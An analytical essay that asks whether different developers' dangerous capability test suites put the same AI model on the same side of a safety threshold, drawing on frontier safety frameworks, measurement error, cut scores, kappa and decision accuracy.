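# Do different dangerous capability tests put the same AI model on the same side of a threshold?

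## How a test suite becomes a verdict about a model

A dangerous capability test measures how well an artificial intelligence (AI) model performs tasks that bear on serious harm, such as troubleshooting the laboratory work behind a biological weapon or exploiting flaws in software. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, run these tests before they release a model. They compare the results with a capability threshold, which is a described level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. The verdict is their classification of the model as above or below that threshold. Because each developer chooses its own tasks and runs them in its own way, one developer's results alone cannot show whether another developer's tests would have put the same model on the same side.

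### Safety frameworks and their thresholds

Developers write down their thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, along with the dangerous abilities they look for, how they test for them and the protections they will have in place once a model shows them. Twelve developers had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Laws now address some of the same matters. OpenAI (2026) issued a companion document in May to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act, while keeping its own framework as the foundation.

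The makers of the strongest public models each have a framework. The versions in force in late 2026 are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

All three companies have a threshold for models that help people with limited skills or resources develop biological weapons. Anthropic's, called CB-1, covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. OpenAI's, called High, covers models that give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Its level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers a model that gives people with modest resources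 enough uplift, in scenarios the company uses for reference, to raise the expected harm by a severe amount. Uplift means help beyond what people could manage without the model.

These three thresholds express roughly the same idea, but they measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Anthropic gives no baseline year for CB-1, though for its higher threshold it suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A person with a 2023 chatbot already has some help, so a new model adds less against that baseline than against the other two.

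The definitions differ more for more advanced weapons. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of novel weapons. A model meets it if a well-resourced team could use the model to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. OpenAI's Critical level covers models that can either enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat or complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a "regulated or novel biological threat" through connected equipment, without human intervention. A model that could make a known, regulated pathogen by itself would therefore reach Critical, but it is far from obvious that it would reach CB-2. Google DeepMind has no separate level for novel weapons. It has instead added a lower "tracked" level for attacks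 that would do significant but not severe harm.

Only two of the three companies can be compared on cyberattacks, because Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. OpenAI's High level covers a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets. A model is Critical if it can, without human intervention, find and build working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies from a high-level goal. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. Google DeepMind has a single level, "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale", and leaves much more to the judgment of whoever applies it.

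### From a threat to a verdict

These thresholds all describe real-world harm, which no developer can test directly by giving a novice a model and waiting to see whether a weapon results. Developers instead rely on a series of substitutions, and two developers can diverge at any step.

The process starts with a threat description that specifies who the attacker is, what they already have, and which step they cannot manage alone. Google DeepMind sets its critical capability levels by tracing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and identifying the minimum ability a model would need to complete them. Another developer could trace the same paths but disagree about which step the attacker needs help with. A written test may be adequate if the attacker lacks knowledge, but it is a weak substitute for testing help with hands-on laboratory skills.

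The developer then turns the threat into a test suite, which is the set of tasks, with its scoring and running conditions, that one developer or evaluator uses for one hazard. OpenAI's 2025 framework describes biological tests that cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of a biological agent, and include troubleshooting laboratory processes. OpenAI gives biological tests priority over chemical ones and uses them to judge the combined category, so a model with unusual strength only in chemistry might go largely unnoticed. For CB-2, Anthropic has used an RNA sequence design task, as MCNAIR noted in an outside review of one of Anthropic's judgements. Troubleshooting and sequence design are different skills, so a single model may not be the best at both.

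The next step is elicitation, in which a tester uses prompts, tools, repeated attempts and a computing budget to bring out a model's full ability. OpenAI tests at the most capable settings, using a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons and the best available scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. It still treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what users may later get out of the model. Google DeepMind likewise aims for suitable scaffolding and computing power. However, in the October 2024 entry of its public policy history, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low.

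The number of attempts a developer allows can by itself change a score a lot. If a model solves a task on one try in five, a developer that allows one attempt will record a success 20% of the time. Allowing ten independent attempts and counting the best raises that to about 89%, because the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.8 to the tenth power, or roughly 11%.

Someone must also combine the task results into a score, and the method they choose can change the verdict. Suppose a model solves 80% of the tasks in each of four stages of weapon-making and 20% in the fifth. Its average across the stages is 68%. But if an attacker needs every stage to succeed, the 20% may be the number that matters. A developer that scores by the weakest stage will judge the model much less dangerous than one that takes the average.

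The developer then needs a cut score, the score on a particular suite that it takes to mark the capability threshold. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests, which are performance levels fixed in advance that suggest a model may have crossed the capability threshold. Google DeepMind's "alert thresholds" are meant to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment, so they include a safety buffer, and they can draw on expert opinion as well as scores. If a model sets off an alert and the company concludes that it is still far from the critical level and that the risk remains acceptable, the response may include updating the alert threshold. Anthropic has moved furthest from fixed cut scores. It writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, and it relies on argued cases.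 It concedes that, under this approach, one company's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

The last step is human judgment. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and may ask for "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming (attempts by specialists to get dangerous help from the model) or laboratory studies, before making a recommendation to the company's leadership. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate.

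Decision-makers also differ in how they handle uncertainty. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that test results and expert assessments had left it unable to rule out the Critical level for a coming model, Astra, so it tightened its security controls. Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.1 above CB-1 and below CB-2, and said it held this judgement with some uncertainty. The hazards and models were different, so these cases don't show which company is stricter. But the same evidence can lead to opposite verdicts if one decision-maker treats a model as above a threshold unless it can rule that out, and another places the model below the threshold on its best judgement.

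Many verdicts come from weighing several kinds of evidence rather than from one cut score. OpenAI refers to "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and Google DeepMind expects its assessments to involve "some level of subjective analysis". In February 2026, Anthropic said that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research now required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Developers sometimes also compare a model with an earlier one. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed the AI research threshold and noted that its abilities there were comparable to those of Claude Mythos 5.

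The mathematics in later sections models a much simpler case, in which a developer runs one suite, gets one score and compares it with one threshold. This describes an automated test with a preset pass mark fairly well, but other evaluations only roughly. Further evidence can make a verdict more reliable, but it can also give two developers more to disagree about. Real verdicts could therefore differ more or less often than those in the simple case, but the simple case is the one for which an answer can be calculated.

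### Scores and their errors

Suppose a model solves 30 of the 50 tasks in a suite, a score of 60%. Had the developer written 50 other tasks of the same kind, the score would probably have come out a little higher or lower. Educational measurement, the field that studies examinations, deals with this by splitting the observed score in two:

observed score = true score + measurement error

The true score is the score the model would average over endless repetitions of the same kind of test. Measurement error is the gap between that average and the result of one particular run. Nobody ever sees a true score, but it is possible to estimate how large the gap tends to be. If the model solves each task independently with probability *p*, each task contributes a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and averaging over *n* tasks divides the variance by *n*. The square root is the standard error of the proportion:

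standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 50, the standard error is √(0.24 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. An observed score lands within one standard error of the true score about two times in three, and within two standard errors about 19 times in 20, so a result of 60% is consistent with true scores from 46% to 74%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

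An error of this size can change the verdict. If the model's true score is 60% and the cut score is 65%, a fresh set of 50 tasks would put the same model above the cut nearly one time in four. Such cases are not rare, because successive models tend to stay near thresholds.

The figure of 7 points depends on what counts as a repetition. If the developer reruns the same 50 tasks, the score varies only because the model is inconsistent. If the model always solves 25 of them, never solves 15 and has an even chance on each of the other 10, its average is still 60%, but the standard error falls to about 3 points. A developer that gets a stable score on reruns has therefore learned little about how the model would do on another developer's tasks, and the larger figure is the relevant one for that comparison. Even 7 points may be too low, because tasks in a suite often resemble one another. If the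 50 tasks were ten groups of five that the model solves or fails together, the suite would provide only as much information as ten tasks, and the standard error would be about 15 points.

None of this accounts for poor elicitation. A developer that gives a model bad tools lowers its true score on that suite, because "the same kind of test" includes the same bad tools, so every repetition comes out low. Adding tasks would estimate the lowered score more precisely but wouldn't correct it. For the same reason, a model has a separate true score for each suite and each set of running conditions.

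### A verdict is not a position on a scale

If one developer's suite gives a model 60% against a cut score of 50%, and another developer's suite gives the same model 35% against a cut score of 30%, both verdicts are "above", so the suites agree. The scores are not comparable, however. The suite with the lower score may contain harder tasks, and a reader cannot tell whether ten points above the cut score on one suite reflects greater dangerous capability than five points above it on the other.

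Comparing the sizes of results from different test suites requires a common scale. To build one, someone has to run two suites on many of the same models, or include a set of shared tasks in both, and then establish which score on one suite corresponds to which score on the other. This works only if the two suites measure much the same ability. A common scale would show how far a model is past a threshold and how much it has gained on its predecessor, no matter who did the testing.

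It would also show whether two cut scores mark the same level of ability. Matching verdicts can't show this, because two developers can set their cut scores at quite different levels of ability and still agree about every model they have tested, as long as no model has yet fallen between those levels.

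## The argument that matching verdicts are enough

A common scale takes a lot of work to build, and new models and tasks would keep putting it out of date. A fairly simple argument holds that governance can do without one:

1. Developers apply stronger safeguards to a model when they judge it to be above a capability threshold.
2. Equal treatment therefore requires equal verdicts from different suites, not equal scores.
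3. Matching verdicts demand less than a common scale, because two suites need to correspond only at the cut score.
4. Anyone who runs two suites on the same models can measure their agreement by counting, without building a scale.

No one seems to have published the whole argument. The claim about safeguards comes from developers' own policies. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), a guide to designing safety tests, comes close to the claim about equal verdicts. One property it lists for a good threshold is that experts who examine the results should agree on whether a model exceeds it. They need not agree on how far the model exceeds it. The other two claims rest mostly on arithmetic.

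The practices that government testers agree on also don't include a common scale. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) coordinates a network of testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists clear objectives, repeatable methods, uncertainty estimates and separate reporting of each evaluation. The omission of a scale is weak support for the view that matching verdicts are enough, since the list is not exhaustive and the document doesn't record anyone in the network rejecting a scale.

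### What depends on the side of the threshold

The earliest frameworks fit the argument well. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy matched each capability level with protections, and the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not supply them in time. Laws in California, New York and the European Union later built on frameworks of this kind.

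OpenAI's policy works in much the same way. OpenAI does not deploy a model at its High level until it has sufficiently minimized the risks, and at Critical it also requires safeguards during development. When OpenAI could not rule out Critical for Astra, it introduced isolated testing environments and restricted network access, and it paused any internal work with the model if that work did not yet meet the new requirements. Its announcement bases these measures on that verdict and gives no test score.

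Safeguards come in more than two strengths, though. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts models into three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google DeepMind applies some protections before a model reaches a critical level. In 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the next level's tests ahead of time, arguing that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

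The best reply is that a graded policy is a policy with several thresholds. A policy with three tiers has two thresholds, so two test suites must agree at two points instead of one, and each further tier adds another. If safeguards rose smoothly with capability, the suites would have to agree at every point, which would amount to a common scale. The argument therefore gets weaker as policies add tiers, but it still holds up well for policies with two or three.

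Another difficulty is that a company's safeguards may depend on its competitors' models as well as on the verdict on its own. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Such a company may decide to weaken its protections if a rival has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones.

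OpenAI's version of the clause still fits the argument, because it applies when another developer's model has High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. Someone has to judge whether the rival's model is above the threshold, so a clause like this makes matching verdicts more important. If OpenAI wrongly concludes that the model is above the threshold, it may take this as a reason to relax its own protections. Williams and colleagues warn of this error and note that a company relying on a rival's public statements may be relying on tests that are not comparable with its own.

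Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 is harder to reconcile with this argument. It allowed the company to adjust security levels for a model whose capabilities were not "meaningfully different" from those of public models with weaker security. Two models can both be above a threshold and still differ meaningfully, so the company would need to compare how capable they are, not just whether each is above the threshold.

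### Equal verdicts and the distance to the threshold

Suppose one test suite places a model above the threshold and another places it below. A developer using the first suite must add safeguards, and a developer using the second need not. The suites' scores can differ without causing this conflict if the verdicts match, and equal scores would not prevent it if the cut scores differed. So far, the argument that matching verdicts are enough seems right.

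But two companies can agree that a model is above the threshold and still protect it quite differently. Anthropic no longer lists controls for future levels of capability because it found such lists too rigid. Instead, it describes the kind of safety argument a developer should be able to make. Another company might accept a much weaker argument. Equal treatment requires companies to agree on safeguards as well as measurements, and neither matching verdicts nor a common scale of capability would settle which safeguards to use.

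A more serious complaint is that, besides equal treatment, regulators want to know how close a model is to the threshold, so that they can plan, forecast and leave a safety margin. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, argue that thresholds should be quantitative "so that we know when we are approaching them". The guide *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, which asks for expert consensus on verdicts, also recommends testing within a margin of the critical level to track a model's progress.

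Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, show why a margin matters. In their model, an evaluator has a range of tests, each able to reveal a certain level of danger, and reports the highest level that any test has detected. Tests can miss things, so the report never exceeds the true level and often falls short of it. In the simplest case the tests are equally sensitive at every level, with a detection rate *r*. If the AI system is a distance *d* past the threshold, then

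chance of detecting the crossing = 1 − e^(−*rd*)

With *r* = 1, an evaluator detects the crossing only 39% of the time when the system is half a unit past the threshold, and 86% of the time when it is two units past. On average, the evaluator's estimate is about one unit below the true value. A regulator who hears only "below" therefore cannot tell whether a system is well below the threshold or has already crossed it.

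This is a good reason to want more than a verdict, but it does not show that all developers need a shared scale. Bova and colleagues assume that dangers lie along a single dimension, which is convenient for one evaluator's tests but much more questionable across several companies. A developer planning its next model can measure the distance to a threshold on its own tests, though even that is hard. In 2024 Anthropic dropped a fixed sixfold buffer from its testing rules and conceded that evaluation science was not mature enough to predict precisely how large a buffer it needed.

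A regulator who wants early warning can also set a second, lower threshold and check that the tests' verdicts match there too. This would show which models are getting close to the main threshold, but it would not let the regulator rank different companies' models by how close they are or combine their results into one forecast for the industry. Both tasks require a common scale, so the argument that matching verdicts are enough fails if these tasks are essential.

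### Why one matched point can be enough

Let *x* be a model's true score on suite A, and let *g*(*x*) be its true score on suite B. Nobody knows the function *g*. It may be very uneven, but suppose that it always rises, so that a model with a higher score on A also has a higher score on B. Suite A has the cut score *a* and suite B has the cut score *b*. If the two cuts correspond, so that *g*(*a*) = *b*, then

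*x* ≥ *a* if and only if *g*(*x*) ≥ *b*

Every model at or above the cut on A is at or above the cut on B, and every model below one is below the other. The rest of *g* makes no difference. Here are seven invented models, with a cut score of 50% on suite A and 40% on suite B:

| Model | True score on suite A | True score on suite B | Verdict on A | Verdict on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 3% | Below | Below |
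| 2 | 30% | 5% | Below | Below |
| 3 | 40% | 12% | Below | Below |
| 4 | 50% | 40% | Above | Above |
| 5 | 60% | 44% | Above | Above |
| 6 | 70% | 46% | Above | Above |
| 7 | 80% | 75% | Above | Above |

The scores don't reliably show how much more capable one model is than another. Model 4 scores ten points higher than model 3 on suite A and 28 points higher on suite B, while model 6 scores ten points higher than model 5 on A but only two points higher on B. Yet the two suites give the same verdict on each of the seven models. Someone could change suite B so that model 7 scored 99% and model 1 scored zero without changing any verdict.

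If the cut on suite B moves from 40% to 45%, models 4 and 5 fall below it but remain above the cut on A. The cuts are now misaligned, so the suites disagree about every model that lies between them and still agree about the other five. A small error in placing a cut can thus change the verdict on several models where *g* is flat, as it is here between 40% and 46%, and on none where *g* is steep.

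A higher score on A does not always have to mean a higher score on B. The verdicts match as long as the same models reach the cut on both. Two suites could rank the strongest models in opposite orders and still agree on every verdict.

All this concerns true scores. Observed scores contain measurement error, so a model near the cut can get different verdicts even when the cuts correspond exactly. The example also assumes that a given score on A always goes with the same score on B, which is false if the suites measure different things. *Position* (2025), a paper on what capability scores mean, points out that different theories of capability define quantities that are not directly comparable. Under one theory, a score is a model's average performance, while under another it is an estimate of whether the model has mastered each of a set of skills. A model with one very weak skill might pass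 the first kind of suite and fail the second, while a more even model with the same average might pass both. No pair of cut scores would then give matching verdicts for every model.

If two suites measure different abilities, their results can't be placed on a common scale. This also limits what matching verdicts can show, but it is at least as serious a problem for the common scale. The verdicts may still agree for most models, since very weak models will tend to fail both suites and very strong ones will tend to pass both.

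### Finding the point

The weak point in this reasoning is the condition "if the two cuts correspond". Knowing that *g*(*a*) = *b* requires already having found a link between the suites. A critic can fairly object that the argument relies on part of the common scale it is supposed to make unnecessary.

The developers' written thresholds do not establish which test scores would cross them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that in an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, only the upper threshold for AI research had a precise quantitative definition, and the company did not indicate how it would measure that quantity. Two companies can agree on the wording of a threshold and still set very different cutoffs.

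*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that tests built on different assumptions about the attacker give results that can't be compared, and that this often isn't visible in the results themselves. Two test suites may both be labelled "novice uplift" even though one assumes a biology graduate with a laboratory and the other assumes a beginner with a kitchen. The paper compares this to the way agencies rate companies on their environmental and social record. Across six major agencies, the correlations between ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, and differences in which attributes the agencies assessed accounted for 38% of the divergence.

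The reply is that a link is necessary, but only a small one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* itself calls for a common way of specifying the attacker, and does not require developers to agree about which threats are realistic. Developers could describe the attacker's training, resources and existing tools in the same terms, then ask experts to judge which score on each suite marks meaningful help to that person. Developers currently lack even this common description. OpenAI and Google DeepMind measure a model's help against different baselines, so their cutoffs could be misaligned even though their thresholds are worded similarly.

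Data can also supply the link. For the seven models in the table, any cut on suite B above 12% and no higher than 40% gives the same verdicts as the 50% cut on suite A. Only models 3 and 4 determine that range. The other five would help in drawing the whole curve, but they don't affect where the cut can go. Developers therefore need only a few models close to the threshold to match verdicts, rather than the models spread along the full scale that they would need to build a common one. This advantage may be small in practice, because there may be few suitable models near a threshold when developers first need to set their cuts.

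So the claim that verdicts demand less than a scale survives, provided that nobody reads "less" as "nothing".

### Counting agreement

Measuring how often two existing suites agree is straightforward. If evaluators run both on 20 models and the verdicts match for 18, the agreement rate is 90%. They do not have to convert one suite's scores into the other's, or even see the scores. However, they need access to the models and the suites, which companies may be reluctant to give.

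Both suites may be wrong about the same model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a likely way for this to happen. When UK testers raised a model's budget on a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. Two developers that stopped at 10 million tokens might agree that a model was below the threshold even if a determined attacker could get it well above.

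If both suites understate what a model can do, putting them on a common scale would not reveal the error, because both would give the model the same misleadingly low position. Finding the error requires evidence from outside the two suites, such as stronger elicitation or a trial with real people.

Building a common scale may even make the mistake more likely. Under the playbook, testers should use the strongest credible scaffold and budget to find a model's best performance, but the same tasks, scoring, budget and set-up to compare models. A shared set-up can understate a model's capability if it leaves out something the model needs. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber tasks with software that condensed earlier steps to keep the important context, so testers who left this out would have underrated the model.

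Requiring only that verdicts match lets each developer use the set-up that brings the most out of its own model. OpenAI, which benefits from that freedom, is not a neutral party. A developer can also misuse the freedom by choosing a set-up that makes a model look safe. The UK result on budgets still supports the technical point.

Shared tasks and scoring also need upkeep. METR uses them in its estimates of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, so that readers can compare models. When it expanded its tasks and changed its testing software, it had to run models again under the new set-up. The developers would also have to repeat an agreement study whenever a suite changed substantially, but they would only have to check whether the verdicts still matched.

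### The case for a common floor and a unit of harm

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose the most developed alternative in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They want all companies to share a minimum threshold that triggers stronger safeguards and a procedure for measuring whether a model has reached it. Any company could still adopt a stricter threshold. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they propose expected harm as the common unit.

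Their main worry is a race to the bottom. Companies often rely on private tests and set thresholds that outsiders cannot compare or check, so a company can release a model quickly while claiming to honour much the same commitments as its competitors. If one company adopts a weaker trigger, the others come under pressure to match it.

This exposes a serious gap in the argument from verdicts. If two companies raise their cut scores together so that fewer models count as dangerous, their test suites may agree at least as often as before while both companies apply fewer safeguards. A high agreement rate doesn't prevent this, but a common floor does, because it fixes the level of the cut score as well as requiring companies to apply the same one.

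The unit of harm adds something else. For each kind of attack, Anterola and colleagues calculate

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

They then subtract the harm that would occur without AI and add up the differences across all kinds of attack. One illustrative entry is phishing, which tricks people into giving up their passwords. They assume 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of harm per success, for a total of $80 billion. If a model increased the number of attempts by a tenth and raised the success rate to 11%, the total would be $96.8 billion, and they would attribute the extra $16.8 billion to the model.

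Another multiplier represents how the company releases the model. It is 1 for public access through an online interface, lower for tighter access, and can be higher if the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work). Under the paper's central assumptions, public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year. To bring that harm below $1 billion, the company would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of the public level.

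No collection of verdicts could produce that last figure. A verdict of "above" means that a model needs stronger safeguards, but doesn't indicate how strong they should be. Expected harm also lets a regulator compare a threshold based on what a model can do with one based on the damage it might cause. It can also show that a model is too dangerous for public release but perhaps acceptable for a small group of vetted users.

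Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their numbers are very uncertain. They start from an estimate of $500 billion in cybercrime damage a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They then rely on their own assumptions about how that total divides among kinds of attack, the effects of AI and the release multipliers. About 73% of the additional harm comes from ordinary crime such as phishing, and the calculation leaves out any help AI gives defenders. Their only strong claim is that the additional harm from public access exceeds $1 billion, which holds across the whole interval. I would not use these estimates to decide which of two similar models is worse, and the researchers do not try to.

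Setting a floor for biological weapons is harder still. The paper counts casualties instead of dollars and does not reach a usable floor. No existing test combines coverage of the whole path to an attack with room for stronger models to score higher and the confidence of the wider research community. There have also been almost no sophisticated attacks to check an estimate against.

For automated AI research, the paper bases its threshold on the speed of AI progress rather than expected harm. A model crosses the proposed threshold if it causes AI progress to run at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. By this measure, progress up to Claude Mythos Preview ran at about 2.7 times the earlier rate, so the method gives a distance to the threshold as well as a verdict. But the scores came from benchmarks Anthropic selected, so they cannot be compared directly with the public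 version of the same index.

Expected harm also depends on the tests used to estimate it, so if two developers' suites give different chances that an attack will succeed, the formula produces different amounts of money. A shared measurement procedure removes that disagreement, and it can produce a verdict without any estimate of harm. Anterola and colleagues accept this for their lowest cyber trigger, a yes-or-no result on a simulated company network, which they say would stand even if the harm figures changed. A regulator could therefore adopt a common floor where a suitable test exists, and let companies use their own suites above it, long before anyone has a reliable scale of harm.

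## Agreement, correctness and reliability are different things

Someone will eventually run two test suites on the same models and report that the verdicts match for, say, 90% of them. That figure does not show how often the verdicts are right. Depending on which models were tested, it may not even show that the suites can identify the same dangerous ones.

### Counting the matches

When two suites test one model, the pair of verdicts falls into one of four cells:

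| | Suite B: above | Suite B: below |
|---|---|---|
| Suite A: above | Both above | Only A above |
| Suite A: below | Only B above | Both below |

Raw agreement is the share of models in the two matching cells:

raw agreement = (both above + both below) / all models

If two suites agree on 90% of the models tested, one model in ten would face different safeguards if its developer had used the other suite. A high agreement rate can still leave many disagreements. Lathrop (2015), in *Practical Issues in Estimating Classification Accuracy and Consistency with R Package cacIRT*, scored more than 2,800 students' answers to a 46-question test in two ways, by counting correct answers and by using a statistical model that allows for differences between questions. The two methods gave the same pass or fail verdict to 93.3% of the students, but 192 students passed under one method and failed under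 the other.

Two suites can also match often without having much to do with each other. If both put 95% of models above the threshold, they will match on about 90% of them even if each picks its "below" models at random. Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

chance agreement = (A's share above × B's share above) + (A's share below × B's share below)

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

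Kappa is 1 when the suites agree on every model, provided that they use both verdicts. It is 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce, and negative when they agree less often than that. Here are two invented panels of 20 models:

| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both above | 9 | 18 |
| Both below | 9 | 0 |
| Only A above | 1 | 1 |
| Only B above | 1 | 1 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
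| Chance agreement | 50% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |

In panel 1, each suite puts half the models above the threshold, so chance would produce 50% agreement. The suites actually agree on 90% of models, which is 40 of the 50 percentage points between chance and perfect agreement, so kappa is 0.80. In panel 2, each suite puts 19 of the 20 models above the threshold, so chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, slightly more than the suites' actual agreement of 90%.

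A kappa of 0.80 means that the two suites divide these models in much the same way, but both could be dividing them in the wrong place. The kappa of −0.05 is a reason to be wary of "below" verdicts, because each suite put one model below the threshold and the other suite put that model above it. A company with a "below" from suite A therefore could not cite suite B's record in support. Two excellent suites could still produce the same table if 18 of the models were far above the threshold and the other two were very close to it, as might well happen in a panel made up only of recent frontier models.

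Kappa therefore depends heavily on which models are on the panel. If the evaluators added ten weak models to panel 2, and both suites put all ten below the threshold, raw agreement would rise only to 93%, but kappa would jump from −0.05 to 0.86, even though the suites would be no better and would still disagree about the same two models. On a small panel, changing a single result can matter almost as much. If suite B had also put the one model that suite A put below the threshold there, kappa for the original panel of 20 would have been 0.64.

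The same thing happens with real data. In the National Center for Education Statistics' figures on scoring consistency for a 2004 US reading assessment, two questions had 96% exact agreement, but kappa was 0.89 for one and only 0.58 for the other. The kappa formula implies that chance agreement was roughly 64% on the first question and 90% on the second, where nearly all the answers presumably received the same score.

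Requiring test suites to reach a fixed kappa would therefore be a bad idea, because a company could meet the requirement by adding easy cases. Mellenbergh and van der Linden go further in *The internal and external optimality of decisions based on tests*, arguing that kappa is unsuitable for measuring the consistency of decisions at all. That seems too strong, because kappa is a useful check on a lopsided panel as long as the four counts are reported beside it.

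The counts also show the direction of the disagreements, which neither raw agreement nor kappa does. If both split models in panel 1 had been above on suite A and below on suite B, agreement would still be 90% and kappa would still be 0.80. But if the split models are always above on suite A and below on suite B, the likely cause is misaligned cuts, and companies have a reason to prefer suite B. Two splits are too few to establish this, since they would fall the same way half the time by chance, but ten splits in the same direction would be hard to explain by chance.

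### Being right

To judge whether a verdict is correct, someone has to know which side of the threshold the model is really on. If the truth takes the place of suite B in the table, the four cells give three more measures:

decision accuracy = (correctly above + correctly below) / all models

false "above" rate = models wrongly put above / all models

false "below" rate = models wrongly put below / all models

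In *Classification Consistency and Accuracy for Complex Assessments Using Item Response Theory*, Lee (2008) estimated how often a mathematics test gave 500 pupils the right verdict, using a pass mark chosen for the study. About 91% of the verdicts were right, about 5% were wrong passes and 3 to 4% were wrong fails. Two versions of the test would have given the same verdict to only about 88% of the pupils, with a kappa of about 0.74.

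Two suites can agree less often than each is right, because an error in either verdict can cause a mismatch. If each has a 90% chance of being right about a model, and their errors are independent, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so they agree 82% of the time.

When two suites aim at the same threshold and disagree about a model, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 10% of models, at least 5% of all their verdicts must therefore be wrong, whether or not their errors are independent. For the same reason, two suites that are each 95% accurate must agree on at least 90% of models. But suites that agree often may still be inaccurate, because they can both be wrong about the same models.

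Suppose that only one model in a panel of 20 can give a novice dangerous help. It seldom solves the key tasks on the first attempt but usually does within ten. The developers of both test suites allow only one attempt, and both suites put all 20 models below the threshold. Raw agreement is 100%, and each suite is 95% accurate. Kappa is undefined because chance agreement is also 100%, so the formula divides zero by zero. The false "below" rate is only 5%, although both suites missed the one dangerous model.

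Even if kappa had a value, it would not necessarily reveal the problem. If the panel included a second, stronger dangerous model that both suites put above the threshold, kappa would be 1.00 even though both suites missed half of the dangerous models. When dangerous models are rare, a regulator should ask for false "below" verdicts as a share of the dangerous models rather than of all models. Otherwise a suite that puts every model below the threshold will appear very accurate.

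Lee's accuracy calculation compares each verdict with the pupil's true score on the same test. For a capability suite, it would show how often measurement error pushes a model across the cut score, but it would not detect poor elicitation, which lowers the true score itself. The two suites that allow one attempt might be 99% accurate by this measure and still miss the dangerous model every time. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, describe accuracy as closer to validity than consistency is. Validity concerns whether a test supports the use people make of it.

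Some specialists object to calling any pass or fail false. In *Standard Setting, Cut-Scores, and Incorrect Decisions*, an exchange between James and Stone, Stone argues that a standard is a particular body of content that someone has decided to require. People may disagree with where it lies, but that doesn't make a pass or a fail false. This argument has some force for examinations, where the examiners decide what a pass means. It has less force for dangerous capabilities, because whether a novice could carry out an attack with the model but not without it is a matter of fact. How much help counts as "significant" is still a decision, and two companies that decide it differently may both be right by their own definitions.

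### Why reliability was the wrong answer

Well before anyone tested AI models for dangerous capabilities, schools ran into much the same confusion between scores and verdicts. The standard measure of a test's quality was its reliability coefficient:

reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

A reliability of 0.9 means that 90% of the variance (a measure of spread) in a group's observed scores reflects real differences between its members and 10% reflects measurement error. Under the usual assumptions, reliability also equals the correlation between scores on two parallel forms, or interchangeable versions of the same test. Reliability suits tests that rank people, for instance to fill a limited number of places.

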